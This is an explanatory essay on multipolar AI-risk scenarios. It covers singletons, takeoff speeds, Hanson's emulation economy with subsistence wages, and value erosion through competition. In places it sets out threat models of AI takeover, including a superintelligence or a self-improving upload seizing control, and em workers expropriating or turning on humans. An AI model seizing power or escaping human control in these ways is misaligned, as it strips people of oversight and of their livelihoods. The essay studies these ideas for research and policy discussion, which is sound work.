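# Multipolar slow-catastrophe scenarios in AI risk writing, 2008 to 2014

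## What are singletons, fast takeoffs and multipolar outcomes?

Writing on AI risk describes two broad ways AI could ruin the human future. In a sudden takeover, one AI system, or one group controlling such a system, takes command of the world before anyone else can respond. In a multipolar slow catastrophe, many AI systems, firms, states and digital minds keep competing without any of them taking command, and the competition gradually erodes what people care about. In one version, digital workers multiply until each earns barely enough to cover its running costs. In another, the economy becomes enormously wealthy but no conscious being is left to enjoy it.

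The takeover scenario dominated this literature between 2008 and 2014, but the same authors also wrote about gradual catastrophes, and some had described them years earlier.

### The authors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined much of the vocabulary. He was in Yale's philosophy department when he published *Existential Risks* (2002), and he later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks* (Moore, 2016) counts the institute among several academic think tanks urging people to plan for improbable threats to civilisation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was also a research associate of the institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote about AI systems that improve themselves and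 how to give them safe goals.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over how quickly an AI could improve itself. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts, both about digital copies of human brains. The field was small, and Bostrom's 2002 paper had already cited Hanson's 1994 article on copied minds and his 1998 model of a race to colonise space.

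### Bangs and whimpers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the category that includes both futures. An existential catastrophe is an event or process that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. It need not kill many people. A civilisation that kept growing for a million years could still have suffered one if it had lost nearly everything that made growth worth having.

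Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into four classes, two of them named after T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through accident or malice. In a whimper, a civilisation of technologically enhanced beings arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only as a minuscule part of what could have been. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches that enhanced stage. In a shriek, the enhanced civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

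AI takeover appears in this scheme twice, as a bang and as a shriek. Bostrom's example of a bang is a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) that receives a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence that seizes power and runs the world by faulty goals counts as a shriek.

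Apart from a catch-all for the unforeseen, Bostrom thought two whimpers had significant probability. One was slow conquest by an extraterrestrial civilisation, which he was content to leave to later generations. The other was value erosion, the gradual loss of what people care about because competition rewards agents that lack it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) developed this idea at length and called the losers of the competition eudaemonic agents, meaning agents that stay conscious and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake.

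A whimper takes a long time to play out, but Bostrom thought the chance to prevent it might pass early. Choices in the near term might put civilisation on a track that leads to the bad outcome, and once the evolutionary process was under way, it could be difficult or impossible to stop.

### Singletons

In 2002, Bostrom suggested remedying slow decline by deliberately steering evolution, for instance by taxing agents that spend nothing on the pursuits we value. Untaxed rivals would outgrow any society that did this alone, so some authority would have to apply the policy everywhere. He called a world with such an authority a singleton, borrowing the mathematical term for a set with one member. The word later became associated with AI takeover, but it originated partly in this proposal.

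Bostrom (2005) gives the fullest definition of a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that he wrote that year and published in a journal in 2006. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

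A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart all fit the definition. Bostrom also allowed for singletons with no government. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures together would count as one agency in his broad sense. A moral code could also produce a singleton if everyone adopted it and it was prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. Such a code might spread by telling its followers to favour other followers, because once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, the holdouts do better by joining.

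The inhabitants of a singleton could pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and choose its policies through elected representatives. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, and people could go about their days almost unaware of it.

All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of such problems were arms races, a colonisation race that uses up the resources of space, extreme inequality after one group gains a technological lead, and evolution towards dystopia. He weighed this benefit against the danger of making the whole world depend on one system. When a state ruins itself today, its neighbours may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its reformers a better model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

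He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would strengthen this trend, while widespread cryptography might slow it. A decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) was another of several routes to a singleton.

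### Intelligence explosions and takeoffs

The AI route depends on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at such work would design better machines than humans can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, turned this into a rough model:

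Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom called his expression, which divides the first by the second, merely qualitative because nobody had specified how to measure its quantities. At some stage a system may pass what he called the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its improvement and gains in intelligence also raise optimization power. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly when recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence.

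The takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability, and it ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Both human levels are fixed as of 2014. How long the takeoff lasts is separate from how soon it begins, so someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last only a few hours.

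Bostrom divided takeoffs by how much people can do in response. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and better preparations replace most of those made before the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The outcome may be settled before anyone notices anything, so humanity's fate depends on precautions already in place. In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, people can use existing institutions but cannot build new ones. In Bostrom's example, cheap digital minds flood the labour market over several years, and laid-off workers press for a guaranteed living wage or for special taxes on employers who use the new labour.

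Bostrom granted that fast and moderate takeoffs have no precedent, since the agricultural revolution took centuries to millennia and the industrial revolution took decades to centuries. He still judged a slow takeoff improbable, because he expected efforts to improve machines to surge, and improvements to come easily, once machines neared human level.

### From speed to power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The concept links the speed of a takeoff to the number of powers left at the end. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) explains Bostrom's argument that a project gains such an advantage if its lead over its rivals grows big enough, and that a faster takeoff widens the lead. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months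 to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts a week, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If it lasts thirty years, six months is a sixtieth of that time, and the runner-up has decades to copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. Even when the two projects' takeoffs overlap, accelerating growth can leave a project that started only slightly later far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

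A decisive advantage leads to a singleton only if its holder chooses to use it. Joshua Fox, a reader of Grace's summary, suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after the Second World War, when it had a few atom bombs and no nuclear rival. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing most of its manufacturing and would hardly have collapsed from losing a few cities. Bostrom gave several reasons to think that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton.

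Paul Christiano, another writer on AI risk, contributed a dissent to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually earns more by selling the technique than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he disagreed about how fast the changes would be. Short of such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

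Slow takeoff is less closely tied to a multipolar outcome than fast takeoff is to a singleton. A slow takeoff makes it likely that many powers will remain afterwards, but the world could then unite by treaty or through converging values, as Bostrom's examples allow. A lead might also become decisive without an overnight jump. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defends a version of that claim for a transition ten to a hundred times faster than the Industrial Revolution, but concedes an important flaw in the original argument.

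### Multipolar outcomes and copied brains

AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* traces the term "multipolar scenario" to *Superintelligence* and defines it as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. "Multipolar" and "singleton" are not quite opposites under this definition, because a planet that drifted into a shared moral code would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense even though nobody had taken it over. Writers in this period mostly had a simpler contrast in mind, between one dominant power and many powers.

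A multipolar outcome is possible however capable AI becomes. Grace points out that the copies of one AI program could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody an advantage, because different owners would use them for different purposes. She thinks this is what usually happens with a new technology.

Most of the multipolar scenarios from these years assume whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain closely enough to map its network of neurons, then run a working model of that network on a computer. Bostrom calls the resulting mind an upload and Hanson calls it an em, short for emulation. If the process succeeded, it would preserve the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Bostrom (2009) writes in *The Future of Humanity* that an upload would not age, could keep backups, and could make any number of copies of itself. On fast enough hardware,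 it might also live through a year of experience in an hour, nearly 9,000 times the human pace.

Copying drives the economics of uploads. A human child needs about fifteen years to mature, but a copied adult has all the original's training as soon as it starts to run. Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days or less, far faster than any economy has grown. Without limits on copying, the population would grow until average income was near subsistence. This is called a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would always return the poor to that level. Hanson based his picture of an em economy on this mechanism.

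*Superintelligence* describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the quarrels that hamper human organisations. A superorganism is a group of related digital minds whose members will even sacrifice themselves for the group.

Emulation could also produce a singleton. Bostrom's 2002 list of "shrieks" includes a single upload that improves itself, uses each improvement to find the next, and dominates the world while everyone else remains at roughly human level. Here too, the outcome depends on speed. More recent authors use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a related loss of control that does not require emulation, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces their participation.

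### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened the exchange with Yudkowsky on 12 November 2008 by asking readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. It keeps its improvements to itself and works in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and used Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart understood in 1962 how computers could speed up the making of better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds would do better.

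He then listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, including how easily information leaks between rivals and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. He gave the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

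The posts ran on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an entry on the community's discussion forum LessWrong. "Foom" is their word for an abrupt rise in an AI's capabilities, much the same as a fast or "hard" takeoff.

### The main texts in order

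- **1994:** Hanson publishes "What If Uploads Come First" in the magazine *Extropy*.
- **2001:** Bostrom drafts *The Future of Human Evolution*. His website gives 2004 for the first version, but his 2002 paper already cites a working paper from 2001. It came out in the collection *Death and Anti-Death* in 2004, and the journal *Bedeutung* reissued it around 2009.
- **2002:** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*, with an outline of the evolutionary whimper in an appendix.
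- **2005:** Bostrom writes *What is a Singleton?*, which appears in a journal in 2006.
- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky hold their debate, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. MIRI publishes the collected posts in 2013.
- **2009:** *The Future of Humanity* appears in a companion to the philosophy of technology.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.

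## Why would digital workers push wages down to subsistence?

A human contract lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, so when demand for contracts rises, firms bid for the existing lawyers and fees can stay high for years. A firm that employed ems could copy its best lawyer as soon as it had a computer to run the copy on. Copying would be profitable as long as an em lawyer earned more than its hardware, power and upkeep cost. Each copy would increase the supply of lawyers and lower the fee a little, until the fee only just covered those costs. Human lawyers would have to match that fee, even if it didn't cover their food and rent.

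The argument assumes that copying is cheap, that some minds, though not necessarily most, will agree to be copied, and that no authority can stop them.

### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who does not care whether more beings like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch while the original kept her job, spouse and possessions. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether its earnings covered some minimum standard. If lawyers earned well above that minimum, the copy could even begin life in debt for the price of its own brain and body, so copying would need only a lender who expected repayment.

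Even if most uploads refused such an offer, lawyers' pay would fall if the few who accepted were too many to conspire to keep it high. They would keep copying themselves until pay reached roughly the lowest wage any one of them would take. The profession would grow, but many of its old members would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the remaining lawyers would be copies of one woman. In trades where no upload had experience, copies would also borrow money for training. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because the first uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

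Wages could stop falling at either of two limits. At what Hanson called the values limit, hardly any capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. At the lower subsistence limit, any further cut in living standards would damage an upload's work so badly that it could not earn enough to pay for even the reduced standard. Few people today would work for subsistence pay, so wages would settle at the values limit if values never changed. Hanson expected values to change, because the uploads most willing to accept low pay would leave the most copies. But he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run, and uploads would keep any leisure that improved their work enough to cover its cost.

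### An illustration in dollars

Suppose, for illustration, that an em initially costs $800,000 a year to run and that the cost halves every two years. At first, ems make sense only in the best-paid jobs. After eight years, an em costs $50,000 a year and can compete with a human who earns that much. After sixteen years, it costs $3,125. If nothing limits copying, wages fall with the cost, so a worker on $50,000 who noticed no competition for the first eight years loses about 94 per cent of their pay over the next eight.

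Falling wages do not make an em poorer the way they do a human, because the em's expenses fall too. Human food and housing do not get cheaper as fast as computers do, so a wage that keeps an em running could be too low to feed a person.

Hanson expected ems to replace workers one profession at a time. In "Emulations Go Foom", his main post on ems in the 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, dozens of groups try to build an em once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Those that succeed start selling ems when one costs substantially less than the wages in some profession whose members they can scan. Regulators and customers then take months or years to accept them. Hanson doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, so he expected competition to soon pass the lower costs on to employers.

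### Why machines have raised wages so far

Average wages have risen over the long run, although people have feared for their jobs since the first mechanised looms. In 2008, Hanson offered an explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He pictured the tasks in an economy as a landscape beside a rising sea, with machines doing the tasks under water and people doing those on land. When machines get cheaper or better, the water rises and floods some tasks that people used to do. But better machine work also raises the value of the human tasks that go with it. Mass production of cars in the 1920s lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Economists call the first effect substitution and the second complementarity, and complementarity has mostly been stronger.

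Ems would upset this balance because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything. Hanson pictures the jobs people still do as land above a rising waterline. Most of that land is a wide plateau just above the water, so a small further rise floods the whole plateau at once. A few jobs might remain because some rich people want human servants and entertainers, and wages for those jobs could rise. If ems took those jobs too, most people could not live on their wages.

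### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had earlier worked the argument into a standard model of economic growth:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents set how much each input matters. More computers make each worker more productive, so M complements labour. Hanson then let L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people.

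An investor will pay for a machine worker only if its wage covers the interest on its price and the loss in its value as newer computers get cheaper. This gives a threshold:

wage = computer price × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

While computers are expensive, wages are below the threshold, so nobody builds machine workers and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for wages to meet the threshold, investors build machine workers until the two are equal. Hanson held the interest rate and the rate of price decline constant, so from then on wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices, which he assumed halve every two years.

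Total output also grows faster. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years, assuming α is 0.25, β is 0.5, γ is 0.02, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent. Adding machine workers shifts labour's weight in the equation to computers, whose price is falling fast, and growth rises to 45 per cent a year, which doubles output every 18 months. The number of machine workers has to double about every ten months for wages to keep halving while output grows this fast.

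Hanson also tried a version of his model in which some jobs stay exclusively human and carry a fifth of labour's original weight. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it. So human wages fall only if machines can take essentially every job and computers keep getting cheaper at roughly their late twentieth-century pace.

The growth rate is much less certain. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson estimated it from history instead. Growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and he inferred that another such jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Even doubling every three months would be several times faster than in his formal model, but wages would fall in either case.

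### Horses and comparative advantage

Bostrom opened chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* with Hanson's scenario, in which cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly in a lightly regulated economy with secure property. He compared the human workers in it to horses. Horses became more productive with carriages and ploughs, but cars and tractors later replaced them. By Bostrom's figures, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many surplus horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue. The population has since recovered to just under 10 million, mostly because richer Americans can afford to ride for pleasure.

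The economist Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in 1966. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that tests it, gives a slower decline than Bostrom's, 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, which would leave nearly 8 million horses in 1950. A reader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments* (2013) also dates the low point to 1960, at just over 3 million. Bostrom's numbers seem to make the decline too fast, though all three accounts show that the horse population collapsed.

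The essay is most useful on the period before the collapse, when new forms of transport created more work for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could pull about fifty times as much as a horse with a cart, but canals did not make horses redundant, because people shipped far more goods. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because railways needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. In 1900 a forecaster could have cited centuries of evidence that new machines would keep creating work for horses. The petrol engine ended that pattern because it could replace horses in almost every job. A long record of rising human wages is weak evidence against Hanson for the same reason.

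The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's notes on this part of the book, quotes him as expecting smart machines always to complement human workers, though not the same workers as before. He thinks the people best at working with machines will become very rich and will employ others as something like personal servants, such as therapists, coaches and persuaders. He appeals to the law of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising where their disadvantage is smallest.

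The law of comparative advantage ensures that a weaker worker can do something useful, but the work may not pay enough to live on. The horse essay gives a small example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should put the horse on one acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer does better to sell the horse.

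Cowen's servants would be safe from this competition only if their clients specifically wanted humans. Bostrom also allowed for this preference, and imagined trillionaires paying extra for goods made by people. If enough customers shared it, human wages could hold up much as they do in Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, though ems would still compete with their own copies.

### Recent models of full automation

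Economists have returned to the question with models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. These models do not require brain emulation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into small tasks of varying complexity, which machines take over as technology advances. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which removes tasks from people, and the accumulation of capital, which keeps labour scarce and therefore valuable. In this model, wages may rise forever if the supply of ever more complex tasks never thins out too quickly. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks humans can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Pay may start to fall before then if automation gets ahead of investment. Emulation fits the case in which wages collapse, because a faithful em can do whatever its original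 could.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of JVI slides on the same work, connects this to Malthus. Before industrialization, land was the bottleneck, and people could always produce more labour by having children. In the industrial age, labour became the bottleneck and grew valuable. With AI, labour becomes reproducible again.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less bleak result about pay. In his model, AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, or compute. Wages for an hour of work settle at or below the value of what the compute needed to replace it could produce elsewhere. They stay above zero and on average end up higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. Output rises in proportion to compute, and the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations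 a second and the compute the economy could eventually reach at 10^54, so the combined brainpower of billions of people would be a tiny fraction of the total.

Hanson and Restrepo both tie the human wage to the machine that could replace the worker, but the wage dwindles in Hanson's model and levels off in Restrepo's because they differ over what happens as machine labour multiplies. Hanson lets investors add machine workers until the last one only just repays its ever-falling cost, and he assumes that each extra round of inputs yields less than the one before. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and assumes that each new unit is as productive as the last. His economy has no equivalent of the fixed supply of land that Malthus's argument relied on. Korinek and Suh find that scarce factors that can't be reproduced may worsen the fall in wages. Much of the disagreement therefore depends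 on whether a growing population of digital workers would run short of something, such as energy or building sites.

### Living on capital

People who lost their wages would not necessarily be poor. Bostrom noted that workers have historically received roughly 70 per cent of the world's income and owners of capital roughly 30 per cent. AI that replaces workers is capital, so the owners' share would approach 100 per cent of a vastly larger total income. If humans owned that capital, humanity would be enormously rich even without wages.

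Some people own nothing, which averages obscure. According to Bostrom, about 30 per cent of Danes and Swedes report debts greater than their assets. Some people without wealth would have pension rights, and others could depend on charity or the state. He reckoned that after such growth a single country could give everyone on Earth a generous living wage with the share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

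In 1994 Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying shares and property, and even by selling fractions of their future wages. If most people owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, they could stop working and still get richer. To help those who lost out, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He admitted in a footnote that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

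Bostrom also described a much grimmer long run, in which most biological humans might become rentiers, living on savings or state support without working, and the payments might shrink until they barely kept anyone alive. These people would live among anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality they could not afford, and some might take drugs to slow their metabolism and save on food. At the extreme, he imagined barely conscious brains in vats, saving up for a technician to clone them. In *Superintelligence 18*, Grace doubted this was likely. She thought humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, did not lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and did not multiply too fast. None of those risks seemed very large to her.

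Owning capital may protect people less than it appears to. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that most of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to new firms and sectors, so anyone whose savings were in established companies fell behind. Bostrom added that a skilled investor can earn more than the market rate, so machines that managed their own money might outpace human owners and eventually hold nearly everything. Both arguments concern relative wealth, and Bostrom noted that a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can still be a growing fortune.

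The risk that human owners would be robbed is harder to dismiss. In the comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman argued that self-interest restrains the powerful mainly because they can trade with other people or tax them. That restraint disappears once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. He added that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority, which is what human owners would be. Hanson thought such fears paranoid. He usually compared ems to short people, who do not plot to kill the tall in their sleep because the two groups live, trade and marry together. For the same reason, he wanted ems to use the same banks and markets as everyone else. The comparison fails in an important respect, because short and tall people need each other's work and ems would not need ours. However, ems would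 need enforceable contracts with one another, and a general seizure of property could put those at risk.

### Who pays for the newcomers?

Grace's remaining condition concerned population. The human population has grown a thousandfold in 9,000 years, and for most of that time it grew as fast as the economy, which kept incomes near subsistence. The economy has grown faster than the population only since the Industrial Revolution. Human populations take decades or centuries to double, but Bostrom thought a population of digital minds might double in minutes and quickly fill all the available hardware.

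Whether digital workers' poverty would spread to everyone depends on who supports each new mind. Bostrom imagined clans that begin with some property and choose their own policies. One spends its wealth and becomes poor. Another invests but copies its members without limit, until they die almost as fast as they reproduce. A third adds members more slowly than its capital grows, so each member gets richer. If parents must provide for their own offspring, the third clan can stay rich while the others become poor. If new minds draw on a common pool, the third clan pays for the second clan's copies, and in the limiting case everybody lives at subsistence.

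A tax-funded income might rescue unemployed humans, but if every new em could claim it too, the payments would fund em population growth until the money ran out. A state could avoid this by excluding ems from benefits, a possibility Bostrom considered, but most minds might then have no safety net.

Settling space would not help for long. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that people could stay ahead of the trap by spreading through the universe faster than they multiplied. Another replied that the volume within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. Even if settlers left Earth at the speed of light in every direction, doubling the time since departure would only multiply the volume by eight. Between year 100 and year 200, the territory would double three times, while a population that doubled every year would double a hundred times. Even a population that doubled only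 once a century would be growing faster than its territory after about 430 years.

### The working lives of copies

Cheap copying would also change how long a worker lasts. An em that needs sleep occupies a computer while it rests. Bostrom observed that an employer might save money by deleting a tired em each evening and loading a rested version the next morning. The em would lose its memory of the day, which would rule out jobs like writing a book, but a shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Employers would train a few ems continuously for years and make millions of copies of the best every day. A typical copy might live for one subjective day, waking with memories of graduating top of its class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech.

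Shulman doubted that workers would put up with this. In the 2008 debate he imagined millions of copies of one worker, Alice, who learn that Google is about to evict them all from their hardware. He asked why they would not fight, or look for allies among other ems who expected the same fate. Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that people with ordinary personalities have accepted slavery, mass starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly when they lived in poor cultures that supported such things. He added that owners could build tracking devices into em bodies, introduce new versions gradually so that no large group became obsolete at once, and test candidates in simulated revolts. They could even let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and shut the workers down. Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but he thought they would also help a government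 run a loyal army of ems and establish a singleton.

Bostrom thought it hardly mattered whether the workers were legally free. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends everything on necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities. If a law raised wages above that level, investors could copy the workers who were most willing to give the surplus back. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* called this step fanciful, because workers near subsistence have little to donate and employers need only find people who will accept low-paid copies of themselves. In the same discussion, Hanson rejected the comparison with slavery, writing that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. He said a poor em would have to work long hours but need never be hungry, cold or ill.

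## How could competition select against human values?

Suppose two ems do the same job for the same wage, and a normal day's pay just covers the cost of running them. One spends her evenings playing music because she loves it. The other works through his evenings and saves the extra pay to buy hardware for a copy of himself, who cares as little for music as he does. After enough rounds of copying, hardly anyone plays music, although nobody has banned it and the first em enjoys it as much as ever.

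Value erosion is this process on the scale of a civilisation. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the term to the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, but the idea is older.

### How small advantages add up

*The Selfish Machine* discusses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection in connection with AI. Individuals must differ, some of their differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must inherit those differences. The individuals need not be biologically alive, and none of them has to want the result.

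As an illustration, take a population in which 1 per cent of agents work all the time and the rest keep their hobbies. Each type passes its habits on perfectly, and the full-time workers leave 1 per cent more copies per generation. The ratio of workers to hobbyists starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the workers to make up 99 per cent of the population, the ratio must rise 9,801-fold, so the number of generations is:

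ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924

If a human generation is 25 years, this takes about 23,000 years. If the agents copy themselves every week, it takes less than 18 years. With an advantage of only 0.1 per cent, it would take about 176 years of weekly copying.

Yudkowsky discussed the general rule in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). It comes from an equation named after George Price:

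change in a trait's average per generation = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and relative fitness is an agent's number of copies divided by the population average. This short form of the equation applies when copies resemble their originals. In the illustration, the workers' share rises by a hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation, but by a quarter of a point per generation once the two types are equally common. After 241 generations, about a quarter of the way through, nine in ten agents still have hobbies.

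Yudkowsky wanted to discourage people from seeing evolution everywhere. He argued that selection produces large changes only if the link between trait and fitness lasts for many generations, inheritance is faithful, new variation keeps arriving, and births frequently replace a significant fraction of the population. The illustration assumes a lasting link and faithful inheritance.

### All work and no fun

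Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes one scenario in which consciousness disappears and another, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which beings remain conscious but no longer do much that is worth doing for its own sake. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and sport because enjoying them helped their ancestors to reproduce. Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that this would keep helping people reproduce. The fittest way of life might be repetitive, high-intensity drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

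The workers might not be miserable. In a passage of *Superintelligence* republished by the website Qualia Computing as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warned readers against imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. Selection would have shaped the workers' feelings too, and an em who loved the job might well outperform one who hated it. In the earlier paper, Bostrom objected that the world would be radically impoverished even if its workers were conscious.

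He did not predict this outcome. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to continue in good directions because it has already produced minds, consciousness and culture. He replied that any observer would see such a record, however unlikely it was. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, every observer would still live on one of the others. And even if intelligent life had been almost certain to arise, conditions could change so that evolution began to eliminate what it had produced.

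The most obvious objection is that people today have more leisure than their ancestors and show no sign of losing their taste for it. Bostrom answered that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires do not fit our present surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, because evolution gave people desires for sex and for raising children, which led to descendants reliably enough before contraception. Couples in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expected people eventually to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control, unless a culture that prized large families spread first.

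Assadi adds that technology has recently changed too quickly for selection to catch up. A practice that gives a country an advantage under one set of technologies may be useless a few decades later, before the countries that adopted it have displaced the rest. If technological progress eventually slows, such a practice could stay advantageous long enough to take over. The comfort of the past two centuries is therefore weak evidence about a long future in a mature economy. Whether such a future would be joyless depends on which traits turn out to be competitive.

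### Could art and play survive as display?

Many animal traits and behaviours that look useless have a use. Only a healthy peacock can bear the handicap of a large tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthier mates. Human art, wit and generosity may similarly show intelligence or resources that others can't observe directly. Future minds might therefore keep playing and making art because doing so would demonstrate their quality to employers and allies.

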